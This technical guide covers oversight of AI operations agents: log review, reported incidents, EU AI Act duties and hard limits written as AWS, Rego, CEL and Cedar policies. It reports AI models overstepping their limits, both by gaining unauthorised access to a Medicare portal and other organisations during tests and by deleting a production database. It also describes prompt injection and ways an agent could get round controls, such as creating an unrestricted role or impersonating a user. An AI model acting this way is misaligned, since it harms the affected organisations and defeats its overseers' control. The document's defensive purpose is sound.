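or just under 10%. For a 95% chance, the team would have to read about 26,000 calls. If a sample of 1,000 contains no violations, the team can be 95% confident only that there are fewer than about 300 among the 100,000 calls. Samples are more useful for estimating how often common faults occur and for checking the other methods. A sample of calls that the detector did not flag, for example, may reveal a frequent kind of violation that it misses. METR used a random sample for a similar purpose when it tested whether its transcripts covered the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

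A second model can review material that an exact query cannot interpret, such as a shell script, and it can read far more than any team. Suppose it reads the detector's 1,010 alerts and dismisses 95% of the false ones and one of the 10 real ones. A person then has about 59 alerts to read, 9 of them real. The team saves about 16 hours of reading but misses one violation. These rates are invented, but a team can measure its own model's rates by planting known violations in a test log.

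A second model used to review the log may share the agent's mistakes, particularly if both are built on the same model. It also reads text that the agent wrote or retrieved, which could mislead it as it misled the agent. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn, in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and that people may struggle to understand and verify that oversight. The reviewing model should therefore have no power to change infrastructure or close a case permanently, and people should regularly check a sample of the alerts it dismisses.

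A team with ten hours a month could run its exact queries on every entry, read the 200 most consequential calls and the 59 remaining alerts, and still have time to read about 340 calls chosen at random, including some that the second model dismissed.

### Two late discoveries

The following two cases involved models that AI companies were training or testing, rather than a company's operations agent. They still show how long an action can go unnoticed when nobody examines the record.

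In the most serious of the Australian incidents, an unreleased OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026 UTC (19 June in Australia). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

| Australian date, 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
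|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model gains access | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the access | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI writes in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), reproduced by IT-Online, that it began reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity after the Hugging Face incident in July, and that this review identified the Australian activity in mid-August. The Hugging Face incident prompted the search, but OpenAI's records must already have held evidence of the Australian access for the review to find it. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI also failed to notice the Hugging Face intrusion until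 after it was contained.

Services Australia did not raise the alarm either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the access, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports.

Better review could have shortened only the first 54 days. For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew about the access but had not told the agency. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary hearing that the company had learnt it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Nian and colleagues' audit detection latency measures only how soon someone could find a violation, so it includes neither delay. A team should also measure when someone actually finds the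 violation and when the affected party learns of it.

A late review also has more records to search. OpenAI's review now covers 50 petabytes and costs more than US$500,000 a day, even with AI to sift the records, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*. The company has notified over 100 organisations and expects to notify more. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI found on 29 September that its agents had also accessed a New South Wales government website in June. The Guardian attributed the late discovery to the volume of data.

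The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* credits new measures, including real-time monitoring of models during tests, with letting OpenAI alert New South Wales within 48 hours. But the 48 hours began when OpenAI found the access, at least 91 days after it happened. Real-time monitoring may catch the next case sooner, but it played no part in detecting this one, which happened in June and was found in September through a search of old records.

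On 30 July 2026, Anthropic announced that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests, in incidents dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* describes the discovery as recent, so the earliest incident had probably gone unnoticed for months.

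The trigger for Anthropic's discovery is less certain. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the Australian hearing that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face intrusion and found no similar breaches of Australian government sites. The same review may have uncovered the three earlier cases, since the disclosure came two weeks after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, but Orr's testimony, as The News International reports it, doesn't confirm or rule this out.

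Delays of this length matter when an organisation decides how long to keep its logs. If the Medicare portal had kept its logs for 90 days, the AWS default for management events, Services Australia would have confirmed the vulnerability two days before losing the entries from the day of the access. With the same retention period, the New South Wales website would have lost its June entries before OpenAI found the access.

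### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sets a minimum log retention period longer than 90 days, but only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system. A company that builds an operations agent for itself can be both.

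Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be designed to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and they must support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that the system generates automatically, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Each is responsible only for the logs under its control and must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. If a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor may control the trace while the customer controls the approval records, so the contract should specify who keeps which records and how the other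 party can obtain them.

The duty covers logs that the AI system generates. A cloud provider's control-plane log comes from a different system, so a deployer could arguably comply with Article 26(6) while letting that log expire after 90 days and losing its second source. A team should keep both logs for the same period, and six months may be too short. OpenAI's review reaches back to November 2025, about eleven months before the October hearing.

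Keeping a log is also a different duty from reading it. Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions, but sets no frequency for reviewing logs. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The deadline runs from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident, so leaving a log unread can delay both the discovery and the report.

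None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, the date in the March version of Sharif's draft. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as machinery and medical devices, that existing EU safety laws cover.

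### When an infrastructure agent is high-risk

Most operations agents would probably not be high-risk. In the text adopted in 2024, Annex III covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Critical digital infrastructure includes cloud services and data centres, but an agent working on it is covered only if it is intended as a safety component. Under the Act's recitals, a safety component directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, or people's health and safety and property. Examples include systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. Components that serve only cybersecurity are excluded.

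An agent that restarts servers for a car-rental service such as PocketOS therefore falls outside the category, even if it could badly damage the business. An agent that adds capacity at a large cloud provider probably does too, because it keeps a service available and does not protect people or equipment. An agent that controlled the fire alarms in the same provider's data centres would probably be high-risk.

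An agent that maintains the servers that run a gas company's pressure alarms is difficult to classify. Its stated purpose is routine maintenance, which suggests that it is not a safety component, but the Act's definition also includes components whose failure endangers people or property, and a bad restart could silence the alarms. The provider could also try to rely on Article 6(3), which exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. It would have to document why the exemption applies, and an agent that chooses its own repairs is hard to describe as performing a narrow task.

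### What the Act leaves open

Even for a high-risk agent, Article 12 does not specify which tool calls to log, which fields an entry needs, or how to protect entries from alteration. It lists minimum log contents only for certain biometric identification systems. A log could satisfy the article's general wording and still lack the approval field needed to check the production-deletion rule.

As Sharif says, the Act does not settle how agents should log their activities. Article 12 does not oblige companies to follow a recognised standard, though doing so may make it easier to demonstrate compliance. In his March draft, Sharif describes Article 12(2) as requiring logs to conform to recognised standards or common specifications, but that wording comes from the European Commission's 2021 proposal. The adopted paragraph lists the purposes of logging instead.

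In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the high-risk requirements, including logging. Two projects deal directly with Article 12: prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight, and ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging. Both were still drafts at the end of 2025, and the Commission proposed the postponement partly because the standards were late. If a provider follows a standard, its system is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, but only once the standard is finished and the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

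## What makes a limit enforceable

A log can show that an agent deleted a production database, but stopping the deletion requires a limit. PocketOS had written rules for its coding agent, and Railway had an approval step in its own agent, but neither prevented such a deletion. A hard limit is one that holds regardless of what the agent's model outputs. Security engineers have had a test for such limits since 1972.

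### The reference monitor

The test comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Locks, guards and encrypted lines could keep out strangers, but not a malicious user with a legitimate account. The report proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. Like the malicious user, an operations agent has a valid account, and nobody can say in advance what it will request.

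Anderson sets three conditions for the mechanism that does the checking:

- **Always invoked.** Every request goes through the check. If some programs are exempt, they become part of the security mechanism, and the other two conditions apply to them as well. Engineers now call this property complete mediation.
- **Protected from alteration.** If a user can change the mechanism, its decisions mean nothing.
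- **Small enough to verify.** People must be able to analyse and test it completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

Anderson applies the conditions to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Treating GCOS III itself as the mechanism would not meet the conditions either, because with its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and test teams had already broken into it several times.

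A modern team can fail in the same way. Suppose a gateway checks all of an agent's tool calls, but a deployment pipeline can change production without going through it. If the agent can edit the pipeline's scripts, the pipeline is part of the security mechanism, and the team has to protect and verify it too.

The reference monitor also depends on correct information from outside it. Anderson assumes that the system can identify each user, which for agents requires the separate identities described earlier. The monitor also enforces the list it is given, even if that list is wrong.

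### Prompts, reviewing models and approval settings

The table applies the three conditions to controls that teams commonly use.

| Control | Always invoked | Protected from alteration | Small enough to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | No separate check runs | No, other text can change its effect | No |
| Second model that reviews tool calls | Yes, if software runs it before every call | Partly, since the agent's text can influence it | No |
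| Approval prompt that the user can switch off | Only while it is on | No | The software can be, the person's judgment cannot |
| Rule at a gateway | For calls that pass through the gateway | Yes, if the agent cannot edit the rule or settings | Yes, if the rules and engine stay small |
| Cloud provider's permissions | For requests to that provider | Yes, if the agent cannot change its own permissions | The customer's rules can be, but the customer has to trust the provider's software |

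An instruction in a prompt influences which call the model proposes, but no program checks the proposed call against the instruction. A reviewing model can do this check, and software can make every call wait for its answer. But nobody can test the reviewing model completely, because its answer depends on the wording of whatever it reads.

Whether an approval prompt is part of a hard limit depends on who controls the setting. If an engineer can switch the agent to an autonomous mode, the prompt is only a convenience for that engineer. If the gateway rejects every production deletion that lacks a matching entry from the approval service, and neither the agent nor its user can change that rule, the limit is hard. A program can verify that the approval exists but not that the approver read the request, and a person who gets too many requests may approve them all by habit.

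The softer controls are still worth having. An agent with clear instructions will probably request fewer forbidden actions, so the hard limit will interrupt its work less often.

### The argument for deciding outside the model

Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, argues that "the model is not a security boundary", and that every control should hold even if an attacker has full control of the agent. The paper is a design for Kubernetes and offers no measurements, so its case rests on reasoning that can be set out in four steps:

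1. The model reads text that the organisation does not control.
2. The same model would interpret the rule.
3. Nobody can guarantee that the model will comply.
4. Therefore something outside the model must decide whether an action goes ahead.

An operations agent reads log lines, tickets and labels on Kubernetes objects, any of which an outsider may have written. Text placed there to steer the model is called a prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues treat it as a way around authorization, because it lets the writer act with the authority of the person who started the task. This is a version of the confused deputy problem.

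Letting an agent read only trusted sources works for some jobs, such as adding capacity in response to numerical metrics. It is much harder for fault diagnosis, because logs often repeat text that customers sent. An agent can also make a bad call without an attacker's influence. In the PocketOS case, nobody is known to have planted any text, and the agent still sent the request. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats an agent as untrusted whether a bad call comes from an attack, a model error or the ordinary pursuit of a task.

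If the model that reads the injected text also interprets the rule, one successful injection can change both the action and the safeguard. A designer could remove much of this exposure by giving the rule to a second model that sees only the proposed call, not the logs, though the agent may have copied injected text into the call's arguments. This also moves the decision out of the agent's model. Whether another model should make the decision is still in dispute, and the answer depends on how far anyone can rely on a model to comply.

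The most serious difficulty for the argument is that models are improving. They may come to follow rules more reliably than engineers do, and companies already trust engineers with production access. But the hypothetical agent that broke a rule in 10 of its 100,000 monthly calls already complied 99.99% of the time. A model ten times better would still break a rule once a month, and that one call could delete a production database. A compliance rate also covers only the inputs that were tested, and an attacker looks for others. Millstone and colleagues cite evaluations in which a model's refusal in text did not reliably predict whether it would make the forbidden tool call.

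Some published proofs set theoretical limits on checking or classifying model behaviour, but Millstone and colleagues point out that none shows a particular attack to be undetectable. They also accept that one of their reasons for filtering what an agent reads would weaken if models could reliably separate instructions from data. Better models weaken the case for outside enforcement where a mistake is easy to undo. For an irreversible deletion, a simple check that works equally well with a good or a bad model is still worthwhile.

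A rule enforced outside the agent lacks context. A policy engine that receives a request to run `DeleteDBInstance` on `orders-old` cannot determine from that request whether anybody still needs the database. Its rules may therefore block an urgent repair if they are strict, or allow a harmful change if they are loose.

Engineers can give the policy engine some context, such as the approval, the time or the state of the resource, from sources that the agent cannot alter. They can also compare the agent's behavior with its earlier runs. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system called Agent-Sentry that learns patterns from earlier legitimate runs, applies fixed rules to sensitive values, and uses a model to review only the ambiguous cases. On two benchmarks, it reportedly stopped 94.3% of the injections that would otherwise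 have succeeded and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs. Because it still missed some injections, it is better used as a filter within a hard limit than as a replacement for one.

A rule enforced outside the model can list the actions the agent may never take and those it may take only with approval, and leave the model to choose among the rest. Enforcing such a rule does not require judging whether an action is wise.

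### How limits combine on AWS

A request is usually subject to several limits and succeeds only if the credential, the organisation's ceiling and the agent's own policy all allow it. In AWS, an identity-based policy grants permissions to a role, and a permissions boundary sets the maximum that such a policy can grant to that role, according to AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*. A service control policy (SCP) sets a maximum for the users and roles in an organisation's accounts but, according to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, grants no permissions itself.

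Let $R$ be the set of operations that an agent's role grants, $B$ the set inside its permissions boundary and $O$ the set that the organisation's SCP allows. In an invented example:

$$R = \{\text{describe}, \text{reboot}, \text{delete}, \text{stop logging}\}$$
$$B = \{\text{describe}, \text{reboot}, \text{snapshot}, \text{stop logging}\}$$
$$O = \{\text{describe}, \text{reboot}, \text{snapshot}, \text{delete}\}$$

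The agent can perform only the operations in all three sets:

$$R \cap B \cap O = \{\text{describe}, \text{reboot}\}$$

| Operation | Role's policy | Boundary | SCP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a database | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Reboot it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Delete it | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Stop the audit log | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Take a snapshot | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |

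The role's policy grants too much, but the boundary blocks the deletion and the SCP protects the log. The boundary and the SCP would both allow a snapshot, but the agent cannot take one because nobody granted it that permission.

Another limit can only shrink the result. The session policies that AWS DevOps Agent uses for approved actions work this way, so a session policy that contained only "reboot" would reduce the example to that one operation. Removing a limit can enlarge the result, as AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* warns. Without the boundary, the agent in the example could delete the database:

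$$R \cap O = \{\text{describe}, \text{reboot}, \text{delete}\}$$

An AWS permissions boundary is a hard limit only if the agent cannot remove it. AWS publishes an example policy that stops developers from detaching, deleting or modifying their own boundary, and lets them create new roles only with the boundary attached. An administrator should check that an agent's role has both restrictions, since an agent that could create and use an unrestricted role could bypass the boundary.

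AWS does not always require the role's policy, the boundary and the session policy to all allow an operation. Some resources, such as storage buckets, can have their own policy. If that policy grants a permission directly to the session making the request, AWS allows the request even when the other three do not mention the operation. A bucket's policy could therefore let an agent delete files although nothing in the agent's boundary permits deletion. The SCP would still apply, because AWS applies it to every request from within the account. AWS calls a missing permission an implicit deny and a written prohibition an explicit deny. An explicit deny overrides any grant, so an administrator should write one for each operation that the agent must never perform.

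### A ceiling set by the owner of the data

AWS permissions mainly determine whether a request goes ahead. Out-of-band policy enforcement, a system described by Millstone and colleagues, can also change the request and filter the reply. The researchers all work for Redpanda Data, which runs its own production version of the system. They start with an agent asked to summarise the issues in one engineering project, using a credential that can read many projects. The service that holds the issues treats a request for any of those projects as valid, even though the agent needs only one for the job.

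The data policy owner, who is responsible for the data source, writes an owner policy that sets the most an agent may do with it. Whoever builds the agent can write an agent policy that allows less. A gateway refuses every call by default, and only a rule in the owner policy can make a call eligible. Either policy can still require the gateway to refuse that call or hold it for an outside decision.

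Suppose the owner policy lets agents list issues with the fields title, status and assignee. The agent policy limits the agent to its own team's issues, at most 100 records, and the fields title, status and priority. If the agent requests 500 issues from every team, the gateway adds the team condition to the query, lowers the limit to 100 and returns only title and status. It leaves out priority because the agent policy cannot add a field that the owner policy doesn't allow.

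In the formal model, $S$ is the owner policy, $A$ is the agent and $C$ is the credential. The gateway turns the policies into a plan $\Pi$, which consists of its decision, the narrowed request and the instructions for filtering the reply. If $\mathcal{T}(X)$ is the set of exchanges that $X$ allows, then any exchange $t$ that takes place satisfies

$$t \in \mathcal{T}(C) \cap \mathcal{T}(\Pi_{S,A}), \qquad \mathcal{T}(\Pi_{S,A}) \subseteq \mathcal{T}(\Pi_S)$$

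The agent can do only what the credential and the combined plan both allow. The plan with an agent policy allows nothing that the owner's policy alone would refuse, so the owner's policy sets the upper limit on what the agent can do.

The proof rests on a monotonicity result. Once an owner rule has made a call eligible, another restriction cannot add an action, record or field, raise a limit on the number of records, or expose a value that the gateway had fully redacted. The gateway combines restrictions by taking the greatest lower bound, meaning the most permissive result that still respects all of them. If $M$ is the result so far and $r$ is a new restriction, then

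$$M \wedge r \preceq M$$

where $\preceq$ means "allows no more than". Since an agent policy cannot make a call eligible and can only contribute restrictions, it cannot raise the ceiling. The order in which the gateway reads the rules makes no difference to the plan either.

The result covers restrictions only. A second owner rule that permits something can widen access, so the owner still has to review every new permission. It also excludes masks that search free text for patterns, because a pattern may miss a secret. It rests on five conditions:

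- The platform establishes the agent's identity outside the call's arguments, and every request and reply passes through the gateway.
- The gateway refuses any call that no owner rule permits, and the rules stay fixed while it works out a plan.
- When the gateway adds a condition to a query, both the agent's condition and the new one must hold. If it cannot ensure this, it refuses the call.
- The gateway removes a field from a change only if the service will then leave the stored value as it is. Otherwise a "narrower" change might reset a setting to its default.
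- The facts behind a decision come from a trusted source. When the gateway holds a call for approval, the approval covers that exact call, expires at a deadline and cannot release the call twice.

The identity condition matters because an agent with no policy of its own is limited only by the owner's ceiling. An agent that could hide its identity could therefore escape its narrower policy.

The gateway also needs a description of what each field in a reply means, and most tools do not provide one. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers, of which 234 described the structure of their output. A company that adopted this design would have to write and maintain many of those descriptions itself. Even then, the gateway would enforce the ceiling as written, and software cannot determine whether the owner chose the right one.

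### The Jira and ServiceNow experiment

The researchers tested a simplified version on mock copies of Jira, which tracks work on software projects, and ServiceNow, which handles IT requests. They wrote 71 tasks in 35 groups of related scenarios and ran them on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. They ran each task three times with each of 17 combinations of a model and a set of controls, for a total of 3,621 trials, each with a fresh copy of the data.

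The main measure of harm is a trace failure, which means that protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or the agent completed a forbidden change. Programs checked the recorded exchanges for these failures, and another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether the agent had fulfilled the task. A trial counts as safe and useful if the agent completed the permitted work with the expected tools, had no trace failure and did not reveal a protected fact by paraphrasing it.

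| Outcome, all four models | No data rules | Six rules in the prompt | Six rules and the gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change completed | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

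The prompt rules made the agents much more discreet in their answers but had little effect on what they read or changed. The row for forbidden changes matters most for an operations agent. The prompt rules reduced these changes by about a third, and the gateway stopped all of them.

The fall in trace failures from 57.6% to 0.2% gives more weight to scenario groups with more tasks. Comparing the same tasks with and without the gateway, and counting each group equally, gives better estimates than subtracting one column of the table from another. By this method, trace failures fell by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9), and safe and useful completion rose by 21.8 points (9.5 to 35.2), or by 19.1 points with GPT-5 as the judge.

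The gateway also stopped agents from doing things that people had asked for. Unweighted task fulfilment fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, partly because the policy required the gateway to refuse ten tasks and hold two for approval. Those twelve, about 17% of the total, could not count as fulfilled if the gateway worked correctly. The judge found 71.7% fulfilment on the 54 tasks where the gateway was supposed to narrow the exchange, and 90.0% on the five it was supposed to leave alone. Five tasks are too few to estimate how often such a gateway would obstruct ordinary work.

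In 20 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 played an attacker that had up to 15 turns and could change its approach after each reply. It caused a trace failure in 173 of 231 completed runs (74.9%) with prompt rules alone, and in 2 of 227 (0.9%) with the gateway added. The attacker did not know the policy or probe the gateway's software for flaws, so one that did might succeed more often.

The researchers also tested a reviewing model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which read each message from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and could replace it. The trace failure rate was 58.6% with the reviewer, against 0.0% for Sonnet 4.6 with the gateway, and the reviewer required 930 extra model calls. It saw messages only after the tools had run, too late to prevent exposure or a change. The comparison shows that a check has to come before the action, but not how well a reviewing model would do if it examined each call in advance.

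Even with the gateway, some protected information got out. Across 1,065 trials with full enforcement, four answers contained an exact protected email address that the model had never received. The agents worked out the address from a visible name and the company's usual address format. In another trial, an agent learned about a hidden field from the number of records that matched its searches. Each search was permitted on its own. The section "Permitted actions that still do harm" discusses this problem.

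A fault in the mock services mishandled some combined queries in 116 of the main trials. Excluding those trials still leaves a 40.5-point reduction in trace failures, so the fault does not explain the result. A more important reservation is that the same researchers wrote the policies, the tasks and the definition of failure. A rate near zero therefore shows that the gateway enforced its policies, but not that a company's own policies would forbid the right things.

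For infrastructure, the experiment's largest gap is the kind of change it covered. Its write control restricted which fields an agent could alter in a partial update. The researchers did not evaluate the company's production write controls, the full human approval process, or rules that depend on earlier actions. They also did not measure how much the gateway slowed the agents.

### The Aegis measurements

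Nian and colleagues report that their group's gateway, Aegis, added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls. The delay includes extracting the call's contents, sending them to the gateway, classifying them and applying the policy.

Aegis supports 14 agent frameworks and searches the arguments of each call for signs of risk before it applies the organisation's rules. In tests, it blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set covering seven categories, including prompt injection, unauthorised tool use and data theft. It produced false positives on 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%).

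Even if the 48 attacks were a random sample of everything an attacker might try, a perfect score would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate of up to about 6%, since

$$1 - 0.05^{1/48} \approx 0.06$$

The researchers chose the attacks rather than sampling them at random, so the result does not support even that estimate for attacks in general. An attacker who knew which signs of risk Aegis looks for could also avoid them, and a fixed set of attacks cannot measure how well the gateway would work against such an attacker.

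The false positive rate is also uncertain, because with 6 errors in 500 calls, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.6%. At 1.2%, the hypothetical agent with 100,000 calls a month would have about 1,200 harmless calls blocked or held for a person to review. The test calls were database reads, file reads, API requests and text processing. Restarts and configuration changes look more like attacks, so an operations agent might have a larger share of its legitimate calls stopped.

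Nian and colleagues claim only that such a gateway is practical to build and run. The measurements support that claim, but they cannot show that Aegis is secure. Anderson made the same point about the teams that tried to break into Air Force computers. A successful attack proved that a system had a flaw, but a failed attack would have left the system's security unknown.

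## Writing one rule for three policy engines

Policy-as-code means keeping the rules a gateway enforces in versioned, testable files that a program evaluates. Even a short rule in English leaves decisions to whoever turns it into code. For "No agent may delete a production database", they must decide what counts as an agent, a deletion and a production database.

A team can enforce this rule on the changes Terraform proposes, on a request to Kubernetes, or on a tool call at a gateway. The policy engines at these points use different languages (Rego, CEL and Cedar) and receive different facts about the same deletion. The examples again use the invented database `orders-old`.

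### Rego on a Terraform plan

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source policy engine, and Rego is its language. Terraform can save its proposed changes in a file called a plan and convert the plan to JSON, a text format that other programs can read. In a plan check, OPA evaluates rules on that JSON before Terraform changes anything. Here is a first version of the rule:

```rego
package agents.terraform

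deny contains msg if {
    some rc in input.resource_changes
    rc.type == "aws_db_instance"
    rc.change.before.tags_all.environment == "production"
    rc.change.actions == ["delete"]
    msg := sprintf("%s: production database deletion", [rc.address])
}
```

- `package` names the set of rules, so that a pipeline can ask OPA for the result `agents/terraform/deny`.
- `deny contains msg if` adds a message to a set named `deny` when every line inside the braces holds.
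- `some rc in input.resource_changes` goes through the plan's changes and calls the current one `rc`. `input` is the JSON that OPA received.
- `rc.type` must be Terraform's name for a database instance on AWS.
- `before` holds the database's settings before the change. `tags_all` holds its labels, including those inherited from the team's defaults.
- `actions` lists what Terraform will do to the database.
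- `sprintf` builds the message and puts the database's address in place of `%s`.

A shortened plan to delete `orders-old` looks like this:

```json
{
  "resource_changes": [{
    "address": "aws_db_instance.orders_old",
    "type": "aws_db_instance",
    "change": {
      "actions": ["delete"],
      "before": {"tags_all": {"environment": "production"}},
      "after": null
    }
  }]
}
```

Every line of the rule holds, so OPA returns a set with one message, "aws_db_instance.orders_old: production database deletion". The pipeline has to enforce the rule by halting when the set contains a message, because OPA does not stop Terraform. The pipeline should also apply the same saved plan that OPA checked, because a new plan might contain different changes.

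The plan does not identify who proposed it. The team can either run this rule only in the pipeline that handles agents' changes or pass the user's identity to Open Policy Agent (OPA) alongside the plan, as OPA's *Terraform* tutorial suggests.

Anyone copying an OPA rule from the web should check its age. OPA 1.0, released in December 2024, changed the syntax, according to env0, a vendor of infrastructure software. Older examples begin with `deny[msg] {`, which current versions reject by default.

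### CEL in a Kubernetes admission policy

Kubernetes checks a change at a step called admission control, after it identifies the caller and confirms their permissions but before it stores the change. Administrators can write admission rules in the Common Expression Language (CEL). Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* lists this feature as stable since version 1.30. The API server evaluates these rules itself, so the team need not run a separate policy service.

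Kubernetes has no built-in database type, but teams can add one. This policy uses an invented type called `databases`:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: agents-no-prod-db-delete
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["db.example.com"]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["DELETE"]
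      resources: ["databases"]
  matchConditions:
  - name: caller-is-agent
    expression: "'system:serviceaccounts:ops-agents' in request.userInfo.groups"
  validations:
  - expression: "oldObject.metadata.labels.environment != 'production'"
    message: "Agents may not delete a production database."
```

- `apiVersion`, `kind` and `metadata` identify the file as an admission policy and name it.
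- `failurePolicy: Fail` rejects the request if an expression produces an error.
- `matchConstraints` limits the policy to deletions of `databases` objects in the group `db.example.com`, version `v1`.
- `matchConditions` limits it further to callers in one group. Kubernetes puts every service account in the `ops-agents` namespace (a named section of the cluster) into that group.
- `validations` holds a condition that must be true for the request to go ahead, and the message for the caller when it is false.

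The Rego rule describes a forbidden change, whereas the CEL expression describes an acceptable one. The CEL expression reads `oldObject`, the stored object, because `object` is null for a deletion, according to the Kubernetes documentation.

The policy does nothing until an administrator adds a binding:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
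  name: agents-no-prod-db-delete
spec:
  policyName: agents-no-prod-db-delete
  validationActions: [Deny]
```

The first four lines identify and name the binding, and `policyName` selects the policy. `validationActions` determines what happens when the condition is false. `Deny` rejects the request, while `Warn` or `Audit` alone would let it through. `failurePolicy` covers only errors and faulty configuration, although Kubernetes' *Validating and Mutating Admission Policies* attributes the handling of false conditions to it.

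When `db-agent` tries to delete the database, the policy receives a request that includes these fields:

```json
{
  "request": {
    "operation": "DELETE",
    "userInfo": {
      "username": "system:serviceaccount:ops-agents:db-agent",
      "groups": ["system:serviceaccounts:ops-agents"]
    }
  },
  "object": null,
  "oldObject": {
    "metadata": {
      "name": "orders-old",
      "labels": {"environment": "production"}
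    }
  }
}
```

The caller belongs to the group and the label is `production`, so the condition is false and the API server rejects the deletion. But if `db-agent` impersonated employee 4471, `userInfo` would describe the employee and the API server would skip the policy. A team that uses impersonation for attribution should apply the rule to every caller or deny the agents permission to impersonate.

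### Cedar at a tool gateway

Cedar is an open-source policy language from AWS. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, uses it for the rules at its tool gateway. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the feature's full release on 3 March. A first version of the rule needs two policies:

```cedar
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
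  action,
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway-arn>"
);

forbid(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"DatabaseTool___delete_database",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway-arn>"
) when {
  context.input.environment == "production"
};
```

`permit` and `forbid` set the effect of each policy. The `principal` line matches any caller with an OAuth token (here, any agent). `action` alone matches every tool, while `action ==` selects one. The `resource` line identifies the gateway by its AWS address. The `when` clause limits the ban to calls whose `environment` argument is `production`.

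For a call to delete `orders-old`, the gateway builds this request, shown here in simplified form:

```json
{
  "principal": "db-agent",
  "action": "DatabaseTool___delete_database",
  "resource": "<gateway-arn>",
  "context": {
    "input": {"name": "orders-old", "environment": "production"}
  }
}
```

Both policies match, and the decision is Deny because a matching `forbid` overrides any `permit`.

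AWS's documentation is inconsistent about the tool's name. *Schema constraints* joins the name's two parts with three underscores, while an example in *Understanding Cedar policies* uses two. Policies must validate against a schema that the gateway generates from its list of tools, so validation should reject the wrong name.
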